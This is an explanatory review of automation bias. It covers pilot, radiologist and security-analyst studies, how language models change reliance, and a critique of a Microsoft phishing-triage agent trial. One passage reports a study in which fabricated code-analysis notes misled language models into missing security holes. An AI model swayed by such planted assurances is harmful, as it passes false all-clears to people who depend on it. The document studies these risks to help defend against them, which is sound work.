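# Automation bias when experts rely on language models for high-stakes technical judgement

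## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in the 1990s, when flight computers had started to diagnose faults as well as steer the plane. Other researchers later found it among doctors prescribing drugs and radiologists reading scans. Each aid in those studies did one narrow job. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to text on almost any subject, and specialists now ask them to explain unfamiliar code, judge whether someone has broken into a network, or suggest a diagnosis.

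Suppose an analyst works in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. She spends much of her day on triage, sorting incoming alerts by whether and how urgently they need attention. One log entry shows that a backup program's account logged in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address and copied several gigabytes of files. This could be a backup or a thief using a stolen password. She can look up who owns the address and whether a backup was due, or she can paste the entry into a language model and accept its answer.

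A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the model labels a routine backup an attack, and an analyst cuts off the server. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the model selects entries from the night's log for the analyst to review but leaves out the theft, so she never opens it. Cutting off the server is also a false positive (a harmless item judged harmful), and overlooking the theft is a false negative (a harmful item judged harmless). But a commission error can also lead to a false negative, as when the model labels the theft a backup and she closes the alert because of that label.

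Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. These terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes a way of working, so over-reliance and automation bias can each occur without the other. An analyst who looks up the address, finds a forged record and wrongly agrees with the model has over-relied on it despite making an honest check. Accepting the model's answer without checking it shows automation bias even if the answer is correct.

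### The cockpit experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a waypoint. Each session had 100 such events. Half the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

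The aid gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events, and for 6 others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or about 3%. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them, or about 41%, although they had the same gauges on their screens. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

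In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots rather than students. The pilots, who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft with computer displays in place of most dials, took simulated flights that included automation failures. One failure was a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots shut down the engine even though they held that a warning alone was not enough reason to do so. Mosier and her colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. This is a problem for measuring the bias by interview, because an expert who has followed a machine may sincerely report having checked it.

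### How far experience and training protect

The effect of experience on automation bias is easiest to measure in radiology, because a later biopsy or several years of follow-up can establish what a scan showed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

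Those figures may overstate the harm from bad advice. They compare readings made with good advic​e to readings made with bad advice, without a baseline of the same people reading unaided, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions did not come from a real product.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten mammogram readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the tool had got wrong. On 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. This is a clear example of omission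 error, since the readers had caught most of these cancers when working alone.

On 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% unaided. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that readers searched less when the tool stayed silent and dismissed its false prompts quickly. Another possibility is that the readers, who all read unaided first and aided second, had simply become less inclined to call women back, which would also lead them to catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy cases. The eye-tracking results count somewhat against this, since the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the tool was wrong, but the changes were tiny (0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on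 mammography* (2026) describes the work as a pilot study, and ten readers is a small sample from which to estimate a 32-point drop.

Other imaging studies fit the idea that experience protects readers better against false marks than against cases where the software misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of cases unremarkable when they read alone and only 23.3% when they saw the mark. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. Experience probably helps more with false marks because an experienced reader can look at the marked spot and recognise harmless anatomy, but has no particular spot to check when a cancer is unmarked. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect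 you from AI's influence*, describes an older study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled caught significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

Experts are also poor at recognising their own susceptibility. Requarth describes an experiment on anchoring, in which the first figure or opinion people see influences their later judgement. Researchers showed estate agents property listings with doctored asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly attributed their valuations to the property's features and their professional judgement.

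Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the human-factors research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Kate Goddard and colleagues' 2012 systematic review of computerised advice to clinicians found that wrong advice leads people into commission errors. The way a system presents its advice and the effort needed to verify it both affect automation bias.

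Judging by Skitka's second experiment, the word "prevent" is a little strong. She had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's directives, told others that they must, and taught others about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. The lesson reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students told only that they could check. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member made no reliable difference. Nothing reduced omission errors. The on-screen reminder could not help with these because it appeared only beside directives, and omission errors occur when the aid gives none.

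### Why people defer

The simplest explanation is that people save effort. Checking takes time, the aid is usually right, and after enough checks that find nothing wrong, people stop checking. Skitka tested a version of this with written scenarios. She asked 70 students to imagine a cockpit in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and she told them how reliable each source was. With both sources in front of them, the students followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator probably hadn't looked at the gauges, because if they had read the gauges and discounted them, the same preference should have appeared in the scenarios. An imagined choice with stated percentages is very different from a live one, but the result suggests that the effort of checking is a large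 part of the problem.

A second account is that people treat the machine as an authority, or at least as being in charge. In Skitka's first experiment, the students who most agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made the most commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), and those who believed it made them more accurate also made more. On average, though, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. People can delegate a task to an aid they don't rate highly, and these students seem to have delegated the monitoring.

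In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work, and when they held a more favourable view of AI.

Parasuraman and Manzey emphasize divided attention. Monitoring an aid competes with a person's other tasks, so people monitor it less when their workload is heavy. That would explain why the simulator, with its continuous joystick task, produced so many misses. Divided attention, unlike laziness, also explains how people can look at information without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), a study of clinicians' decision support, discusses people who opened enough information to see that the computer was wrong and followed it anyway.

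These explanations are compatible, and all of them could apply to a tired analyst at the end of a shift, but they require different fixes. If analysts skip checks because checking takes effort, a centre should make it quicker, for example by showing the address's owner next to the alert. If they defer to the tool, the centre should show them its real error rate. An analyst with forty alerts open may need fewer alerts before either fix can help. Making the tool more accurate does not eliminate the problem because, according to the prescribing study, people check highly accurate automation even less and so miss more of its rare failures.

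### What a language model changes

A cockpit aid or a mammography tool gives a conclusion, such as which engine to shut down or which region of an image to examine. A language model also gives reasons. Asked about the three o'clock login, it might reply that the address belongs to the firm's backup provider and that the volume matches a weekly full copy. The analyst would have looked up those two facts herself. The model may have checked neither, but its answer reads as if it had, so she can accept it in place of her own evidence as well as her own conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

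The range of tasks a language model can take on also makes its reliability hard to judge. A person who uses a single-purpose aid for a month learns roughly how often it fails. But an analyst may give a language model a firewall log, a suspicious email and a piece of malicious code in the same hour, and its accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. Bengio and colleagues call this profile of ability "jagged", since leading systems do well on some very hard tasks and fail at some that look easier. Wrong answers are also usually hard to spot. An old gauge might stick or flicker when it broke, but a model's invented explanation reads as well as a sound one. Telling them apart takes the knowledge of the case that the analyst was hoping to get from the model.

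An older tool that missed a harmful entry would have raised no alarm, but a language model asked about the entry may write that it is harmless and explain why. False assurances in a model's input can also mislead the model itself. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models C and C++ functions to audit for security holes, together with notes in the style of a code-analysis program, some of them fabricated. A false assurance that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models' answers disputed them far more often. Taib and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in their mammogram readers, and an analyst who accepts such a model's all-clear without checking it inherits that asymmetry.

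A model can also influence someone who rejects its answer. Requarth argues that noticing a wrong suggestion and noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted are different skills. The analyst may reject the model's answer that the login was a weekly backup, then spend an hour working out which other scheduled job it was while the thief still has access.

Some features of language models can also reduce automation bias. When a model explains its reasons in prose, an analyst can check each claim separately. The analyst can also ask what evidence would change the model's answer, which isn't possible with a warning light. And when the model's judgement is better than the analyst's, taking its advice is good practice.

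### Measuring reliance

Researchers must know which answers were right to tell good reliance from bad. They can then assign each piece of advice to one cell of a small table.

| | Analyst accepts the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. The two rates therefore have different denominators. If a model is wrong once in a hundred cases, its users can have a high over-reliance rate and still make very few errors by following its advice.

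How often experts agree with a model does not, on its own, show whether they have automation bias. For example, two analysts might review the output of a model that classified 90 of 100 log entries correctly. One accepts the 90 correct classifications and overrules the ten wrong ones, so she agrees with the model 90% of the time and makes no errors. The other accepts all ten wrong classifications and overrules ten of the correct ones. He also agrees with the model 90% of the time, but he is wrong on 20 entries.

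The table has a blind spot of its own. Someone who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, because the entry was hard. One remedy is to record a judgement before the advice appears and another after it. The researcher then takes only the cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, and counts how many ended up wrong:

overturned share = (right at first, wrong after wrong advice) ÷ (all cases right at first that then met wrong advice)

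If the analyst was right about 40 entries on which the model was wrong, and switched to the model's answer on ten, the share is 25%. The share of initially wrong judgements that people keep despite correct advice measures under-reliance. The method changes the behaviour it measures, because asking people to commit to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique for making them think before they accept advice. The result may therefore understate over-reliance in ordinary work. The method also can't measure reliance on the model for entries that the analyst never opens.

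An unaided control group avoids both problems. People judge the same cases with and without the aid, ideally after random assignment, and the difference between their results is the aid's effect. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid missed 41% of six events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, so the dullness of the task does not explain the difference. A control group can also reveal the aid's benefits, which a study made up entirely of planted errors cannot. It does not explain any single decision, so the stronger designs also record what people looked at.

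### When deferring pays

Even a well-measured over-reliance rate does not settle whether people should rely on the aid less. That depends on what the errors cost. Deferring to a model pays when the errors it removes, weighted by their cost, exceed the errors it adds, weighted by theirs:

errors removed × cost of each > errors added × cost of each

Suppose 1,000 log entries contain ten attacks. Working alone, the analyst misses three attacks and escalates 50 harmless entries. If she followed the model throughout, she would miss four attacks and escalate ten harmless entries. Deferring to the model therefore removes 40 false positives but adds one false negative. If each false positive wastes 20 minutes, deferring saves a little over 13 hours of work. That is worthwhile only if the additional missed attack does less harm than losing those hours, which is rarely the case. If the model missed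 two attacks instead of four, deferring would reduce both kinds of error, and she would be wrong to insist on her own judgement.

The same calculation can be done with real people's results from Skitka's experiment, which did much to establish automation bias. Students with the aid scored higher overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for students who flew without it. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly. They lost about 2.3 on the six silent events and, as inferred from the averages, about 3.9 on the six wrong directives. The aid therefore removed roughly 11.2 errors and added 6.2. If all errors are equally serious, it was worth having. If an added error is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a removed one, the students were better off with the gauges alone.

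The rule compares the crude policies of always following the model and never consulting it. Following it selectively could work better than either, provided people can tell when to check its answers and checking takes less time than the model saves. The consequences of an error also vary, so an analyst might reasonably accept the model's verdict on a test machine but check an entry about the payroll server herself, even if the model is equally accurate on both.

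Institutions care about automation bias because many of their plans for using AI safely rely on a person at the end of the process to catch mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias erodes that person's ability to meaningfully control the system. Bengio and colleagues class it among the risks to human autonomy and report that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most such systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest.

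## Phishing triage by 167 security analysts

Phishing emails trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious messages, and a security analyst then judges each report. In most organisations, more than 90% of these reports are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog. Microsoft sells an agent to do this triage, which is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It reads the email, inspects the links and attachments, and writes a verdict with an explanation. If the verdict is that the email is harmless, the agent closes the report without waiting for an analyst.

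*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how the agent affects professional analysts. James Bono works for Microsoft, and his paper is favourable to the product. The paper also contains some of the clearest evidence of automation bias among security specialists, because he planted both false-positive and false-negative verdicts and had an unaided group judge the same kinds of email.

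### How the trial worked

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 attacks and 82 harmless messages. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to study. For an attack, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and replaced the explanation with one the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made false alarms in a similar way, and checked that no detail in a borrowed explanation obviously contradicted the email. This produced ten wrongly cleared attacks and five false alarms.

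Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had correctly flagged four attacks and cleared 19 harmless emails. Because of Bono's edits, it had also wrongly cleared one attack and flagged one harmless email. For every email, the analyst could open a folder with screenshots, the source text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and safe copies of attachments. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three arms.

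| Arm | Analysts | Order of the emails | Saw the agent's verdicts and explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | No |
| Aware | 56 | The five flagged emails first | Yes |
| Blind | 59 | The five flagged emails first | No |

The blind arm did not know that an AI had sorted the queue, so its results help separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the verdicts. Bono told the aware arm that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its harmless verdicts about 95% correct. Those figures matched the queue exactly, since four out of five malicious verdicts and 19 out of 20 harmless verdicts were correct. Few new users of a tool have such good information about when to trust it.

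Analysts earned four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. Bono then ranked them on accuracy and speed combined. The top tenth received $85, and those outside the top 30% received $35 if they had made an honest effort.

### What the agent improved

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of work. This figure assumes what Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol, in which analysts read only the emails the agent flags and the agent closes the rest. No analyst in the trial used this protocol. The aware analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono combined their judgements on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

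Most of the gain comes from attacks being rare. When 11.8% of reported emails are attacks, as in the original 93, an unaided analyst opens about 8.5 emails for every attack, while an analyst whose queue contains only attacks opens one. The gain is 6.5 rather than 8.5 because the aware analysts spent longer on each flagged email than the control analysts spent on an average email. If 20% of reported emails are attacks, the unaided analyst opens only five emails per attack and the gain falls to about 4.0.

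Using the blind arm, Bono estimates that 83% of the gain came from the agent's sorting, which lets analysts skip the cleared emails, and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. Most of the time saving therefore depends on the employer trusting the agent enough to let it close reports, not on analysts trusting it.

The other headline figure is a 77% improvement in F1, a score that combines recall (the share of attacks that people catch) and precision (the share of flagged emails that are attacks).

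F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Control analysts had a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.79 and an average F1 of 0.53. With the agent, precision was 1.00, recall 0.88 and F1 0.93. But the perfect precision follows from the method, because the agent raised no false alarms on the original emails, so an analyst who read only flagged emails would have had no harmless email to misjudge.

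The agent's perfect record on 11 attacks is weak evidence that it is perfect. An agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about 9% of the time, and Bono writes that 80% precision and 80% recall align closely with Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. For an agent of that quality and the same share of attacks, he calculates a fivefold gain in attacks found per minute and a 48% gain in F1. These gains are still large, and they are better estimates of what a customer would get than 6.5 times and 77%.

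Recall may suffer when the agent passes on 80% of attacks. The analysts confirm 88% of those, so together they catch about 70%, compared with 79% in the control arm. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at four percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of several points.

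Pinkston (2025) announced the agent's general release in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* with the claim that it "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", which leaves out "per minute". When analysts judged the whole queue, the aware group caught about 4.06 of the five attacks on average, and the control group caught about 4.11.

### False alarms and false all-clears

The evidence about automation bias is in a table near the end of Bono's results. The table splits the analysts' decisions by the agent's verdict. The control analysts' figures show how often people reached the same conclusion without seeing the verdict.

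| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who agreed | Control analysts who agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Harmless, and right | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Harmless, but wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear an attack missed it 46% of the time, while analysts working alone missed such attacks 17% of the time. The wrong verdict lowered the detection rate by about a third, from 83% to 54%, and the additional misses are commission errors.

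Bono writes in his discussion that analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts". His abstract limits this claim to malicious verdicts, and his evidence supports only that narrower claim. The aware analysts were not significantly more likely to confirm a malicious verdict, right or wrong, than control analysts were to reach it themselves. They also spent 53% longer on each attack, roughly 2.8 minutes against the control group's 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes, since nobody could work through 25 folders of evidence in under a minute.) Neither finding applies to harmless verdicts, which analysts accepted much more often than they would have reached them alone.

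Even the narrow claim is less certain than it sounds. Each analyst saw only one false alarm, and with groups of this size a six-point difference is compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise in wrongly confirmed alarms. Aware analysts may have spent longer on attacks partly because they saw most of them in the first five emails, when the task was new, while control analysts saw theirs throughout the queue. The blind arm had the same order as the aware arm and could have settled this, but Bono reports times and verdict-by-verdict accuracy only for the aware and control arms.

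The analysts had good reason to trust harmless verdicts more, because Bono had told them they were more reliable. The agent's explanations may also have contributed. One sample explanation for a malicious verdict describes a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a suspicious domain, which an analyst can check. A sample explanation for a harmless verdict mostly lists things the agent did not find, which gives the analyst nothing specific to check. The mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a similar problem with cancers that the software left unmarked.

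The trial cannot show how analysts came to accept the wrong all-clears, because Bono recorded decisions and times but does not report which files they opened. Some may have skipped the evidence, which would be automation bias in the strict sense, while others may have read it and found the agent's explanation convincing. The aware arm spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, compared with 2.4 in the control arm. This difference isn't statistically significant, and 1.8 minutes is long enough to have looked at some of the evidence.

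### Did the analysts defer too much?

Analysts caught fewer attacks when the agent wrongly cleared them, but the aware analysts also made errors by rejecting correct verdicts. Per queue, they overruled the agent on about 0.5 of the four attacks it had correctly flagged and 2.7 of the 19 emails it had correctly cleared, a total of about 3.1 errors of under-reliance. They accepted half of all wrong verdicts, but these were far less common than correct ones, so over-reliance produced only about one error per queue, a third as many.

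Under Bono's scoring, copying every one of the agent's verdicts would have earned 35 out of 40 points, whereas the aware analysts averaged about 33 and the control analysts about 29. Analysts who wanted the top payment had good reason to agree quickly with the agent, yet many did not.

The scoring treats a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm, but a security centre may weigh them differently. Seeing the "harmless" verdicts made analysts 21 percentage points more likely to clear each of the 19 harmless emails in a queue, which removed about 4 false alarms per queue. It also made them 29 points more likely to miss the one attack wrongly labelled harmless, which added an average of 0.29 missed attacks. On these figures, deferring to these verdicts does more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

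4.0 false alarms removed ÷ 0.29 missed attacks added ≈ 14

Deference was therefore better overall unless one missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to follow up a false alarm, 14 of them take just over four and a half hours. A phishing email that gives an intruder a working password would normally do far more harm than the loss of that time. Many missed emails would do no harm, because the person who reported the message was already suspicious and nobody else clicked on it. The average harm from a miss is therefore hard to estimate, and it will differ between a message sent to one person and one sent to the whole finance department.

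The break-even ratio of 14 is also rough. Given the number of analysts, the true increase in missed attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points, which would put the ratio anywhere from about 32 down to about 9. The calculation also omits the aware arm's six-point advantage on correctly flagged attacks, which could just as easily be chance. If it is real, it adds back 0.24 attacks per queue and cancels most of the loss.

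### Limits of the evidence

The finding about wrong all-clears rests on one decision per person. About 26 of 56 aware analysts missed their planted attack, compared with about 9 of 52 control analysts. This is enough to show that the effect exists, but not to estimate its size precisely. Because each analyst made only one such decision, nobody saw the agent fail repeatedly, and the trial provides little evidence about how trust changes over months of use.

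The planted errors may differ from real ones. Bono made the false all-clears from attacks that the agent had recognised. The attacks it misses in practice are probably subtler, in which case unaided analysts would also miss more than 17% of them, and the agent's false all-clears would cause fewer additional misses. But the agent's explanation for a real mistake would refer to that particular email, and might be more persuasive than a borrowed one.

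The setting probably understated the analysts' skill. They were outsiders judging emails sent to Microsoft employees without knowing the company's suppliers or newsletters, and the survey tool did not let them go back. Unaided, they flagged 35% of harmless emails. The scoring encouraged this, since an analyst who saw even a one-in-four chance of an attack earned more on average by flagging the email. Analysts with local knowledge might raise fewer false alarms, which would leave fewer for the agent to remove. Measuring the benefit in ordinary work would require field studies of security teams.

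Queue order also complicates the main comparison. The aware analysts always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the first five emails, while control analysts could see it at any point. Fatigue, or a sense that the attacks had all come at the start, could account for part of the 29-point gap. Order seems unlikely to explain most of it, because it would also have to explain why aware analysts became so much better at clearing harmless emails. Still, the blind arm's figures would have been a better comparison.

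The trial provides little evidence on whether experience protects analysts from automation bias. The analysts' experience in the job ranged from under a year to more than three years. Those with less than a year had recall eight to nine points higher than the rest, which Bono attributes to junior staff spending more of their day on reported phishing. He does not report whether these analysts were also harder to mislead.

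### Should analysts skip the emails that the agent clears?

Bono recommends the resolve-benign protocol, which Microsoft's product already uses. He argues that showing analysts the emails the agent judges harmless has little benefit, because the analysts are likely to agree with it anyway. But the aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch any of these if the agent closed the emails unseen.

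If an agent with 80% precision and recall triages 1,000 reported emails, 12% of which are attacks, it flags 96 of the 120 attacks and 24 harmless emails. It clears the other 880 emails, including 24 attacks. Bono's accuracy figures and times give three possible outcomes for the cleared emails.

| Treatment of the 880 cleared emails | Attacks caught, out of 24 | False alarms, out of 856 harmless emails | Reading time |
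|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them unseen | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts read them with the agent's verdict | about 13 | about 120 | about 26 hours |
| Analysts read them without the verdict | about 20 | about 300 | about 35 hours |

Closing the unflagged pile unread saves 26 hours of reading but misses 13 attacks, so finding each of those attacks would take about two hours. Reading the flagged pile takes under six hours and finds about 84 attacks, or about one every four minutes. An overworked centre should start with the flagged pile.

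The case for stopping there depends on what else the analysts could be doing and on how much harm a missed attack does. Reading the cleared pile also produces 120 false alarms, which take another 40 hours to follow up at 20 minutes each. That raises the total to about five hours of work per attack found. Many firms would spend five hours to stop an intruder from getting a password, but they would also have to spend it on attacks that nobody would have fallen for. If the agent caught 95% of attacks instead of 80%, the pile would contain only six, analysts would find about three of them, and the work per attack found would rise to around 20 hours. The recommendation therefore makes sense for a very accurate agent but is doubtful for one that misses a fifth of attacks.

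Reviewing the flagged emails is less valuable than the protocol implies. On Bono's figures, analysts who check the 120 flagged emails would correctly dismiss about 11 false alarms and wrongly dismiss about 12 real attacks. That is a poor trade if a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. Analysts may do better in a working centre, where they can investigate further than they could in a survey. But the protocol also stops them from reviewing the unflagged emails, where they found attacks that the agent had missed.

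A centre can save analysts' time by having them read only a sample of the cleared emails. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes such a check at the security company Sophos. The system, which is not a language model, learns from analysts' past decisions and closed 61% of alerts over six months. Sophos sends people a sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed, drawn evenly from every category of alert. The paper estimates a false negative rate of 1.36% from this sample. For all but two of the false negatives, the same incident set off another alert that the system handled correctly, which may not happen with a phishing email.

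Bono's results suggest that the people who check the sample should not see the agent's verdicts, because the bias that the check is meant to guard against would make the agent look better than it is. In the example above, reviewers who read all 880 cleared emails with the verdicts visible would find 13 of the 24 missed attacks and conclude that the agent catches 88% of attacks. Reviewers who read them without the verdicts would find 20 and estimate 83%, closer to the true 80%.

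Another approach is to restrict which alerts the model may close. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) let a language model close alerts only under written instructions with which it had missed no known threat among 100 earlier alerts of the same type. On later phishing alerts, drawn from a large company's real data, the model missed none of 66 threats, but its overall accuracy suggests that it closed only about a third of the harmless alerts. It also missed no threats in two of the other three alert types, but missed 19% in the remaining one. The "known threats" were alerts the company's analysts had escalated, so the test would not count an attack the analysts had dismissed.

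In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also closed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was highly confident. Under that policy, the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated networks, and four attacks in three new ones.

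The security industry is nevertheless moving towards closing more alerts without an analyst seeing them. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) reports that Mike Nichols of the software company Elastic considers a queue of only validated threats the defining goal for a modern security centre. Microsoft has extended a preview version of the phishing agent to some identity and cloud alerts, such as signs that someone is guessing passwords across many accounts, and the agent closes those it judges to be false alarms. Analysts can correct a verdict on a phishing report and teach the agent to handle similar emails differently, but they are unlikely to correct a report they never open. Microsoft does not yet offer this kind of teaching for the identity and cloud alerts.

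## Language models in working security teams

Microsoft's trial showed how analysts respond to wrong verdicts in a survey. Other researchers have followed security teams in their ordinary work, where nobody plants errors and often nobody learns which verdicts were right. These studies are good evidence of how analysts use a model, but weaker evidence of how often it misleads them. The trust analysts report also sometimes differs from the behavior recorded in their logs and tickets.

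### From an alert to a closed ticket

An alert appears when an event in the logs, such as a login from an unusual country, matches a detection rule. The analyst decides whether it deserves attention, looks for related events, gathers background, and then closes the ticket or passes it to a senior colleague. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at one university. Analysts looked up the reputation of an outside address, found which internal address had contacted it, and traced that address to a device and then to the device's owner. Each answer came from a different system, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

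If the log shows that a computer ran a long, scrambled command, an analyst can ask a language model what the command does. When she finishes investigating, the model can turn her notes into a summary. A model with access to the logs can also search them itself and propose a verdict.

### What 45 analysts asked

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned commands, 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly want evidence and make the decisions themselves.

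The tool's limits may partly explain the 4% figure. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so any verdict would have been based on whatever fragment the analyst pasted in. An explanation can also imply a verdict. GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended a next step. An analyst who asks only what a command does, and reads that it installs a routine update, has in effect been told that the command is safe.

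In the logs, one analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months after apparent errors. The researchers did not grade the answers, so they cannot say how many wrong explanations analysts accepted.

### An agent on live tickets

Banstola and colleagues came closer to observing reliance itself. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security centre, where most of the analysts were students. They built an agent that looks up information and drafts the ticket's closing report, with a verdict and a recommended action. For the last four months, they offered it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced. Six people used it on the 108 tickets analysed, which date from late April to the end of July 2026.

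Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in their final reports on 98 of those tickets (91%). This figure overstates how far they deferred to the agent, because an analyst can keep a useful list of evidence and reject the conclusion. They kept the agent's verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). Readers can work out what happened to each kind of verdict from the published totals.

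| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the ticket less alarming. They never overruled an all-clear.

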